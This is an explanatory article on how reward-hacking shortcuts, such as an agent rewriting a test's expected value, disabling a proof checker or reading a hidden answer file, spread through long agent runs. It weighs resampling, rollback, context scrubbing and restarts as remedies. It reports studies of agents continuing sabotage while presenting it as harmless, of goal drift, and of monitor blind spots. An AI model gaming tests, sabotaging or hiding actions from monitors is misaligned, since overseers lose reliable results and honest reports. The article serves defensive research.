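# Resampling, rollback and context resets to stop shortcuts spreading in long AI agent runs

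## How one shortcut can lead to others, and four ways to interrupt it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a file editor, to work towards a goal over many actions. Agents that work for hours or days sometimes take shortcuts, which are actions that satisfy a test, score or instruction as written while defeating its purpose. One shortcut may make later ones more likely, because it leaves traces in the text the model reads and in the files it works on. Engineers have four main ways to interrupt this spread. They can discard the action and have the model generate another (resampling), return the work to an earlier state (rollback), remove material from the text the model reads (scrubbing), or redo part of the work from a fresh start (restarting).

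### Runs, shortcuts and monitors

A run is everything an agent does between receiving a task and stopping. The software around the model drives the run in a loop; Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), from the company that makes the Claude models, calls this software the harness. At each step the model reads its context, which is all the text it has in front of it, including its own earlier messages and the results of its tools. It proposes an action, the harness carries the action out, and the result joins the context for the next step. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, write one step as

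$$u_t \sim \pi(c_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = \mathcal{T}(s_t, u_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(c_t, u_t, o_{t+1})$$

Here $c_t$ is the context and $s_t$ is the environment state, meaning the files, databases and running programs that the agent can change. The model $\pi$ draws an action $u_t$, and $o_{t+1}$ is the result returned. The sign $\sim$ means a random draw, so the same context can yield a different action on a second try. The action appears in both of the other expressions because it changes the environment and becomes part of the context from which the model draws its next action.

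Suppose a company gives a coding agent five days to migrate its invoicing service to a new database. The agent has to move the data, update the deployment scripts and keep the service compatible with the programs that already use it. The company's developers have left a suite of tests that run the service's code and compare its output with known correct answers. At step 40, one test fails. The correct total for a short invoice is 107.50, but the new code returns 107.49 because it rounds each line instead of the sum. The agent changes the expected value in the test file to 107.49 instead of looking for the rounding error. It runs the suite again, and every test passes.

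*The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this test-oracle tampering, which means changing the tests, assertions or expected outputs used to judge whether code is correct. The broader terms are reward hacking and specification gaming. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list test rewriting under environment-level exploitation, in which a model tampers with the tests, tools or logs people use to judge its work. The edit alone doesn't show whether the agent took a shortcut, because changing 107.50 to 107.49 would be ordinary maintenance if the company had decided to round line by line.

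That ambiguity is a problem for a monitor, which is a model or program that examines an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. A monitor's catch rate is the share of shortcuts it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of legitimate actions it flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives comparable figures for a working system that checks many of a coding agent's actions before they run. It flagged 83% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its user's wishes, and 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Those figures are little guide to step 40, because the system looks for destructive or unauthorised actions and doesn't check edits inside the project folder, on the grounds that developers can review them later. If an agent changed the invoice test with its file editor, the system would not check the change.

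### Four channels from one shortcut to the next

Assume that nobody notices the edit, and the migration goes on.

From step 41 the context contains the edit, the passing results and probably a message such as "rounding test now passes". Language models continue the text they are given, so the record of what the agent did serves partly as an example. When another test fails, the context already contains a way to deal with failing tests and evidence that it worked. Research on ordinary mistakes makes this plausible. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) examines assistants whose users reveal a task bit by bit. An early misreading stays in the conversation, and on average the assistant answers less accurately when its own earlier replies are left in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes agents built on small models that repeat a tool call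 they have just seen fail. Shortcuts are different from mistakes, but they would influence later behaviour in the same way, by remaining in the context.

The altered test file can lead to another shortcut even if the agent doesn't remember altering it. On the second day, the agent writes the code for monthly statements, which add up invoices. A separate test expects the correct sum and fails by a few cents. If the agent fixes the rounding, the step-40 test fails instead, because it now expects the wrong answer. Editing the second test's expected value is easier, and a different agent would face the same choice.

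Inherited damage like this tends to persist. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) followed code through three successive changes. When agents built on their own earlier work, at most 24% of the sequences remained fully resolved to the end, and later agents rarely repaired the test failures they inherited. Where the earlier tests still passed, agent-written code was as good a starting point as the developers' own. But passing tests don't protect against the step-40 edit, because its test passes even though the code is wrong.

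The third way a shortcut can spread is through a progress note. Five days of work produce more text than most models can usefully read at once, so agents keep notes or records outside the context (persistent memory) and read them again later. At the end of the first day, the agent writes "invoice rounding test fixed". By the third day, the edit is no longer in the context and only the note remains. The agent builds the tax calculation on the invoice totals and has no reason to look at them again.

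*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied a store of records that an agent both reads and writes. After the first step, the agent wrote every false record in good faith, based on what it had read, and the share of false records could still reach 99%. Runs that started with the same share of false records had opposite outcomes, depending on the first few steps. If progress notes behave like that store, correcting a false note on the first day helps much more than correcting it on the fourth.

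Finally, the shortcut can spread beyond the run. If the company starts a second agent on its refunds service and gives it the finished invoicing code and tests as an example, that agent may copy the wrong rounding, the doctored test, or the general practice of adjusting tests until they pass. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents reference code from a model that had learned to cheat its tests during training. With ten references of the more contagious kind, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. They summarise this spread with a propagation factor, the number by which each handover between agents multiplies a small share of shortcuts. The share grows when the factor is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

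### Four interventions

Resampling replaces a flagged action before it runs. A monitor flags the proposed edit at step 40, the harness discards it, and the same model samples another action from the same context. If the new action is a search for the rounding error, the edit leaves no trace and can't lead to more shortcuts through any of the four channels.

That holds only if the discarded proposal is deleted completely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does something similar to resampling, but its monitor returns the refusal with a reason, and the agent tries again with the refused attempt still in its context. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and turns to a person. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating,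 which their instructions forbade. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a teammate's cheat in the shared record cheated too. A teammate's finished code shows how to cheat in more detail than a refused command does, so the figure is only suggestive here. It is still a reason to delete refused proposals instead of leaving them in view with a label.

The other three interventions act after the shortcut has taken effect. Suppose a reviewer finds the altered test at step 300.

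Rollback returns the run to a checkpoint and continues from there. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the environment state, the context or both. AgentRewind saves the pair $(c_t, s_t)$ before each action, so it restores files and context together. Claude Code lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. If the user restores only the files, the step-40 messages stay in the context. Restoring only the conversation leaves the doctored test in place and removes the agent's only record of having changed it.

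Checkpoints also can't reverse everything an agent does. AgentRewind restores the working folder but cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's checkpoints miss changes that the agent makes through shell commands, so whether a rollback restored the invoice test would depend on which tool the agent used to edit it. AgentRewind also carries a summary of the abandoned attempt into the restored context. This helps the agent avoid dead ends, but a summary that mentioned "adjusted the expected total" would reintroduce the shortcut.

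Scrubbing removes or rewrites selected parts of the context while the run continues. Telling the model to disregard something is much weaker. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), simulated users pressed a wrong answer on seven models and then withdrew it. Instructions and retractions that left the conversation in place restored normal answers in only 2 or 3 of 14 combinations of model and question set, whereas deleting the conversation restored them in all 14. The study tested false claims by users rather than shortcuts by agents, but an instruction to ignore step 40 would have the same weakness.

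Scrubbing can do harm because it leaves the files unchanged. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, paused agents after they had saved a wrong value, edited the history and let another model continue. When the edited history showed the agent saving the correct value, the share of remaining items that the next model got right fell from 50% to 44%. A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Deleting a record is a milder edit than falsifying it, but an agent whose context no longer mentions step 40 has lost the record that pointed to the damaged test.

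A restart can cover one subtask or the whole context. A subtask restart discards the work on one part of the task, and the agent redoes that part from its starting state. For the invoicing subtask, this restores the original code and tests and keeps the rest of the migration. A context reset starts a new context that receives only the task and a written handoff. Anthropic distinguishes a reset from compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary so that the same agent can continue. The company adopted resets because some models hurried to finish as their context filled up, not to stop shortcuts from spreading. A reset doesn't undo changes to the test file, and the handoff may well contain the line "invoice rounding test fixed".

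In every row of the table except the first, a second agent has already copied the code by the time anyone acts. In the first row, the shortcut never runs.

| Intervention | Agent's own messages | Altered test file | Progress note | Second agent's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Rollback | Cleared if the checkpoint includes the context | Cleared if the checkpoint includes the file | Cleared if the checkpoint includes the note | Remains |
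| Scrubbing | Cleared | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Subtask restart | Cleared only if the agent also gets a new context | Cleared | Remains unless someone corrects it | Remains |
| Context reset | Cleared | Remains | Remains, and may enter the handoff | Remains |

Once the second agent has its copy, someone has to find it and repeat the repair in that agent's files and context.

### Contagion and repetition

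Suppose the agent alters another test at step 280. Step 40 may have caused this through one of the channels. If so, this is contagion, which means that one shortcut causes another, in the same run or in other agents. Step 40 is then the seed shortcut, the one that no earlier shortcut caused. But if the model has a steady tendency to alter tests that are hard to pass, and would have altered this one anyway, the second alteration is only repetition.

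We cannot distinguish the two explanations by counting shortcuts. Suppose half the runs in a batch come from a setup that never produces shortcuts, and half from one that produces them at 10% of failing tests, regardless of what happened earlier. Across the batch, a failing test has a 5% chance of ending in a shortcut. Among runs that already contain one, the chance doubles to 10%, even though no shortcut has caused another. Either explanation could therefore fit the finding in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) that models which cheated once in a series of games almost always cheated again.

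To isolate the effect of an agent's history, an experiment has to vary the history and hold everything else constant. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents solved a first problem while seeing either a teammate's accepted cheat or an empty record. They then solved a second problem in the same conversation, where all of them saw an empty record. On the second problem, 70% of the agents who had seen the cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. This difference of 38 percentage points combines the effects of seeing a cheat and committing one, because most agents who saw the cheat probably copied it. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 7 percentage points (39% compared with 32%).

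Clearing away what a shortcut left behind can remove the 38 points, but it doesn't stop an agent that would cheat even with a clean history, as about a third did in these experiments. After a rollback, for example, the same model reaches step 39 with the same failing test and the same context, so it has the same chance of changing 107.50 to 107.49. Resampling discards a flagged action whether or not an earlier shortcut led to it, but it can only discard what the monitor flags.

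## What observed runs show about repeated shortcuts

The simplest way to look for repetition is to have an agent do the same kind of task many times without clearing its context. Roth and colleagues did this with Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word from coloured clues. The agents could browse a set of files that included one with the answer, and the software running the game recorded a shortcut whenever an agent read that file. Each run was ten games in one context, so an agent playing its eighth game still had the previous seven in its context. Three models (GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each completed 20 runs.

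These models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first read the answer file. After that, they almost always read it again, at a rate well above the average for all games. Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never read it in this test.

Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive" and take the repetition as a sign that it is deliberate. They acknowledge that an agent might open a file out of curiosity, and the prompt did not forbid looking around. But curiosity is a poor explanation for opening the same file game after game, so they are probably right. Even so, an agent could deliberately repeat a shortcut without its earlier uses causing the later ones.

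### Runs with more than one shortcut

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined agents working on tasks from three public benchmarks, which are more realistic than Wordle. Three annotators reviewed each of 456 runs selected from more than 31,000. They found shortcuts in 314 runs (69%), and 80 of those contained more than one independent episode. The 69% isn't an estimate of how often agents take shortcuts in general, because the sample includes runs in which someone tried to elicit them.

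The annotators counted episodes as independent only if the agent used causally separate routes, so five attempts at the same route counted as one episode. An agent that read the Wordle answer file in seven games would also have one episode. In another run, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. It switched off part of the checker and submitted an invalid proof, which passed. In the same run, it also started to tamper with saved build files but abandoned the attempt, which was a different route to the same reward.

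So the 80 runs provide little evidence about the kind of repetition that Roth and colleagues measured. In about a quarter of the runs with a shortcut, the agent tried more than one way to cheat. The annotators also recorded causally linked exploits as a single chain, and this rule hides some of the clearest cases of one step leading to another.

The median first attempt at a shortcut came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Like the Wordle players, these agents did a good deal of legitimate work before they tried a shortcut.

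### Longer tasks

If shortcuts lead to more shortcuts, long tasks should turn out worse than short ones, and in programming they do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks whose reference solutions ranged from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features, for instance in a database query that joins two tables and then groups the results. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

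The gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Code size predicts the gap only roughly ($R^2 = 0.21$). Giving the agents more steps to improve their programs did not reliably close it.

Shortcuts probably don't explain most of that gap. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they rarely found deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but failed together, which is closer to ordinary bad engineering. The most striking exception was a supposed C compiler that consisted of a 2,900-line table of precomputed answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, an agent had written a genuine compiler that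 passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program overseeing the work chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A rollback system that returned to the checkpoint with the best score on those tests would also have chosen the table.

Longer tasks give agents more chances to take shortcuts, even if one shortcut doesn't cause another. An agent with a steady 1% chance of cheating at each failing test has about a 40% chance of cheating at least once over 50 failing tests, and a 99% chance over 500.

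Later parts of a task may also give agents more reason to take shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on chains of up to seven tasks in which each task needed the previous one's output. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, somewhat more common in chains of three or four, and much more common in chains of five, after which the rate levelled off. Thaman attributes the sharp increase at five to the fifth task, the first that the agent cannot check itself because the grader uses hidden data.

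Contagion cannot explain that jump, because Thaman counted a chain as exploitative if it contained at least one exploit, and that depends only on seed shortcuts. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because each model attempted only five chains of each length. Still, the jump is a reason to expect shortcuts to cluster late in a run, even if none of them influences the next.

### Why recurrence does not prove contagion

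The earlier batch of two setups showed that mixing runs with different shortcut rates can look like contagion. The effect can be large. For example, 100 runs of a series of games might include 50 high-rate runs, in which the agent has a 60% chance of taking a shortcut in each game, and 50 low-rate runs, in which the chance is 2%. Nothing that happens in one game affects the next.

In the first game, 30 high-rate runs and one low-rate run contain a shortcut, so the overall rate is 31%. About 18 of those 31 runs contain another shortcut in the second game (60% of 30, plus 2% of one), a rate of 58%. Among the 69 runs that began without a shortcut, the rate is 19%. The rates differ only because a run with a shortcut in the first game is almost certainly high-rate, but to an observer who didn't know about the two groups, a shortcut would seem to triple the chance of another.

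More generally, let $p$ be a run's own fixed chance of a shortcut in each game, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p$ across runs. Then

$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{earlier shortcut}) = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \bar p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p}$$

In the example, this is $0.31 + 0.0841/0.31 \approx 0.58$. The apparent effect of an earlier shortcut depends on how much the runs differ, and it disappears only if all runs have the same rate.

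*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. Shortcut rates ranged from 21% to 76% by agent and from 16% to 83% by task type. Suppose we drew half our runs from the task type with the highest rate and half from the one with the lowest, and each run repeated its task, taking the shortcut at that type's rate every time. The overall rate would be 49%, and the rate after one shortcut would be 72%. Pooling the two task types would make one shortcut appear to raise the chance of another by more than 20 points, even though it had no effect.

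Social scientists have known about this problem for decades. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) starts from the observation that people who have experienced an event, such as an accident or unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. The two explanations are heterogeneity, meaning that people differ from the start, and state dependence, which corresponds to contagion.

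### Comparing a run with itself

An analyst can remove the differences between runs by comparing each run with itself, as medical statisticians do with repeated illness. In *Assessing transient carryover effects in recurrent event processes*, Ciğşar and Lawless (2012) asked whether one asthma attack temporarily raises a child's risk of another. They compared the number of attacks that came soon after a previous one with the number expected if there were no such effect, allowing for some children having more attacks than others. In the untreated group of one trial, 121 attacks came within two weeks of the previous one, compared with an expected 80.

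The same idea works for a series of games. If a run has $k$ shortcuts in $n$ games and their order is random, a shortcut should directly follow another $k(k-1)/n$ times on average. A run with five shortcuts in ten games should therefore have two such pairs on average. If all five came in the last five games, the run would have four pairs. Only 6 of the 252 possible orders put all five in a row. In the hypothetical mix of high-rate and low-rate runs, the observed and expected numbers of pairs would match on average, because each run's rate stays constant.

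Comparing the games before a run's first shortcut with the games after it would be misleading, because the earlier games contain no shortcuts by definition. The shortcut rate would seem to rise even in a run where nothing had changed.

This method needs runs with many shortcuts. Ciğşar and Lawless simulated patients who averaged two or five events each, with no carryover effect, and fitting a model that ignored differences between patients often produced a false one. Even with a model that allowed for those differences, it was hard to separate them from a real effect when each patient had few events. The *BenchShield* sample averages fewer than one episode per run, so it could hardly show whether there is a carryover effect, even if the annotators had counted every retry.

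An excess of shortcuts that occur close together would not prove that one leads to another either. A child's underlying health can worsen for a month and produce several attacks, none of which caused the others. Similarly, an agent may take several shortcuts because it has reached a stretch of work that is hard to do honestly, like the fifth step in Thaman's chains.

### Discovering the exploit

The Wordle results do not fit a constant rate of shortcuts. If the chance of a shortcut were 95% in every game, only about one run in 8,000 would get through its first three games without one. Yet the models often started late and then almost always repeated the shortcut. Unless the runs that started late were mostly different from the runs that repeated the shortcut, the chance of a shortcut rose partway through.

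The agent may simply have found the file. Suppose it has a 20% chance of finding the file in each game and always uses it from then on. Its shortcut rate is then 100% after the first shortcut, but averages 64% over ten games. The agent would have cheated as readily in the first game as in the tenth if it had found the file by then.

Another experiment by Roth and colleagues supports this explanation. They varied how hard the answer file was to find, from giving its location in the prompt to encrypting it and burying it among decoys. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, the two models that never cheated over ten games, read the file in every run where the prompt gave its location and in no others, so being given the location seems to have determined whether they cheated. The other three models also cheated less as the file became harder to find. In one reasoning trace, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that a decrypted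 file had worked in the previous game and considered whether the same approach would work again. That looks like reuse of a known trick, but reasoning traces are incomplete evidence. In the coding models that Hu and colleagues trained, the written reasoning often hid the cheating.

Discovery is easy to confuse with contagion because an agent may learn about an exploit by using it. If discovery is the whole explanation, an agent that learned the same thing from an innocent source would behave the same way. An experimenter could test this by telling every agent where the file is before the first game. The shortcut rate should then be high from the start and should not rise after the first shortcut. A further rise would suggest that taking the shortcut has an effect of its own. The test needs agents that sometimes decline a shortcut they know about, since a rate of 100% cannot rise. Differences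 between runs could still explain a rise, so experiments that alter an agent's history directly give stronger evidence.

The invoicing agent might have discovered that nothing stops it from editing the test files. A context reset would remove that knowledge, but the agent could regain it by listing the folder. Making the test files read-only would be better because it would block the seed shortcut as well as later ones. Thaman found that similar measures, including protected files and stricter checks, cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no loss of task success.

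## Experiments that change the agent's history

Vaid changed agents' histories to test whether one cheat leads to another. Other researchers have run similar experiments with arithmetic mistakes, abandoned goals and sabotage. These aren't shortcuts, but they could spread through the context in the same way. The results matter for scrubbing because removing text from the context can only help if that text was affecting the agent.

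### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models repeat a simple task over many turns. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −64, the right answer is −7. In the main experiments the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

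Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But by turn 15 even the best of the seven small and medium-sized models, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. This alone doesn't show that the models became more error-prone as the runs went on, since a constant error rate of 1% per turn would leave only 37% of runs free of mistakes by turn 100.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the last total it reported, even if that total was wrong. Earlier mistakes therefore don't count against later turns, but accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

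Either the length of the context or the mistakes in it could explain the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The invented histories had the same length and format and differed only in their errors. Even when every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

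Larger models have the same problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so length alone no longer caused many errors. They still got worse as the errors in the history increased. This is probably because models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another one.

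This is strong evidence that the context channel exists for honest errors. The models gained nothing from their mistakes and broke no rule. They became less accurate without copying any particular mistake, since the right number changed from turn to turn. A shortcut might spread more readily than an arithmetic error, because it leaves a technique in the context and a record that it passed the test. But a model can also recognise a shortcut as forbidden and avoid repeating it, whereas it usually doesn't detect that it has added two numbers wrongly.

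Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text). One agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent that is simply stuck would also repeat itself.

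### Showing the model less

Sinha and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, hiding most of the history, by giving one model, Gemma3 12B, a sliding window that kept only the most recent turns in its context. The model stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. Some of the gain may come from shortening the context rather than from removing earlier errors, since a window does both.

The running total is also an unusually easy case, because the model needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the new word. The invoicing agent needs information it read on the first day, such as which programs depend on the service. A window of recent steps would discard that information along with the step-40 edit.

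Showing the agent only a window of its most recent steps helps only if it doesn't repeat the shortcut while the first one is still visible. Suppose an agent takes another shortcut on 2% of its steps for as long as it can see an earlier one. With a window of 20 steps, the chance that the first shortcut disappears from view before the agent repeats it is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. With a window of 100 steps, it is about 13%. Each repetition then stays visible for another full window. Scrubbing can remove a shortcut from the history immediately and keep everything else, but someone has to detect the shortcut first.

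Asking the models to check their own work was less effective. In another test, Sinha and colleagues told the models to verify their last total before each new turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their contexts sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering hardly improved, and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

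### Models that think before they answer

Thinking models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this benefit.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text. The software also deletes their reasoning from the context after each turn, so they may approach every turn afresh. In the reasoning the experimenters inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

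This result is weak evidence that scrubbing is unnecessary for agents that reason before they act, as many current agents do, because it comes from an addition task.

A thinking model can work out a sum from scratch, but an agent three days into a migration cannot redo all its earlier work and has to rely on its record of it. Reasoning can also carry a shortcut forward. While playing Wordle, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled that a decrypted file had worked in the previous game.

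### A single false entry

One wrong statement can persist even if it doesn't make the model more error-prone. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off, keep a ledger for up to 400 steps. Each message contained a record with a code and two numbers. The model replied with one line, which included a count of the records so far, and had to point out any code it had seen before. Without intervention, it made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps.

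Serval then edited one of the model's own lines, around step 100, to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false number, and the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model added one correctly each time, so this isn't self-conditioning. The progress note "invoice rounding test fixed" could cause the same kind of error, even if the agent never takes another shortcut.

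Corrections worked just as reliably. In another 20 runs, Serval put a short reminder of the exact count before each later message, and every run returned to the right number within two steps. The experiments did not show whether one reminder would be enough.

Adding text to a context also has risks. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each message, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. A list of the codes the model had already seen helped it somewhat to recognise duplicates, but the count again went wrong in all 20 runs. With the rules of the task repeated before every message, the model made a mistake about duplicates within the first 25 steps in all eight runs. Larger models may cope better, but these results are a reason to keep any correction short and specific, and not to fill an agent's context with general warnings.

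### Taking over another agent's run

During a long project such as a migration, a company might switch from a cheap model to a stronger one when the work gets difficult. The stronger model would then read the cheap model's history as its own.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested such handovers in a simulated hedge fund that Arike and colleagues had built the year before. The system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, told it to maximise profit. Messages within the simulation pressed it to invest in environmentally friendly companies instead. Goal drift means a departure from the instructed goal, which the experimenters scored as

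$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{instructed}} - B_{\text{opposed}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where the numerator compares the money in stocks that serve the instructed goal with the money in stocks that serve the opposing one. The score is 0 if all the money follows the instruction and 1 if all of it goes the other way. Idle cash counts as half.

When the models started the task themselves, all except the older GPT-4o-mini showed close to zero drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had each of the other models take over one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. With thinking switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

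The models had resisted the same kind of pressure on their own, so their drift came from the inherited run. But they inherited a portfolio as well as a context. In a related test, the instructions were to minimise emissions for a while and then switch to profit, and the newer models again took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Most of them put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones they already held, which counts as drift. An agent with a clean context would still have held the same stocks.

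Uncertainty about the instructions also caused some of the apparent drift. When the system prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5-mini went from partial to consistent recovery. Most other models improved slightly or not at all.

Agents recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to go by medical need. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over a drifted run. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task is the main reason. The damage may also have been easier to undo, since an agent can reorder a queue correctly without selling anything first.

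Another of their experiments used the model's own history. An agent maximised profit for 15 steps, then the experimenters edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal instead, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually adopted it, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably.

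The agent in that history had correctly followed the instructions it had at the time. Yet two models were influenced more by the record of past actions than by a new instruction to act differently. Adding "never edit the tests" to the system prompt after an agent has already edited several tests might fail in the same way.

### Continuing sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests from 2026 in which the history contained deliberate wrongdoing. Four Claude models played research agents inside an AI company, and none sabotaged the research when they started from scratch.

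For the continuation tests, a separate model produced runs in which an agent planned and began to sabotage its task. The testers cut these runs off at various points and gave them to each Claude model as its own history. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

In rare cases, the history probably led three of the four models to continue sabotage that they would not have started themselves. These percentages count only the cases in which a model actively continued the sabotage, so we can't assume that Mythos Preview reported or repaired it in the other 93%.

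In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but presented the work as harmless in its output, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A monitor that read only the output would be less likely to catch actions encouraged by earlier sabotage.

The true rates could be higher, because a model that suspects a test may behave better, and the UK AI Security Institute found that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models also sometimes recognise inserted messages as not their own.

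Newer models aren't always more resistant to prefills, which are pieces of text inserted as if the model had written them. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, was slightly more susceptible to them than Sonnet 4.6, though it improved on most measures of alignment.

Sabotage is also much easier to recognise as wrong than most shortcuts. A model that refuses to continue corrupting a safety experiment may still adjust a second expected value by one cent. Vaid's experiments measured cheating itself, so they are a better guide to shortcuts than the 7% figure.

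### Deleting a shortcut or relabelling it

The harness could scrub a shortcut by changing how the information about it appears in the context, rather than deleting it. There is some evidence that appearance matters a great deal.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by a question that was usually about something else. The same advice appeared either as an assistant's answers to users' questions or as excerpts from documents. Presenting it as an assistant's answers raised the share of misaligned replies by 30 percentage points for the financial advice and 32 for the sports advice. With documents, the share stayed below 1%. In one misaligned reply, given after the assistant's answers, the model told someone who felt isolated abroad to cut off their social support.

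The effect disappeared when Liu and colleagues kept the question-and-answer format but labelled the answers as negative examples or as other people's cases, so the format was not responsible. When the answers were presented as a log of an assistant's answers, 3.9% of replies were misaligned, and adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised this to 52.3%. The same instruction raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68.0%. It had no effect when the advice was safe. The harmful text therefore spread misbehaviour when the context presented it as behaviour to continue, but rarely when presented as evidence.

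A warning could override even an explicit instruction to continue. In four tests, 40–56% of replies were misaligned without a warning. When a system message marked the harmful block as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 replies in each test were misaligned.

Not every model behaves like this. Grok 4.1 was also susceptible, but it mostly ignored the instruction to continue when the harmful text appeared as the result of a tool call. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 responded the same way whether the harmful text was in the assistant's answers or in the documents. Relabelling would add little for such models, at least against this kind of spread.

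An agent's context consists largely of its own actions in an unfinished task, so it is more like behaviour to continue than evidence. To relabel the step-40 shortcut, the harness would remove those messages from the agent's own turns and insert a note such as "At step 40, an agent wrongly changed the expected total from 107.50 to 107.49. The test file still contains the wrong value." Unlike deletion, this keeps the information that points to the damaged test. Pakhomov and colleagues found that a note with the mistake and the correct value helped the next model, while a falsified history harmed it.

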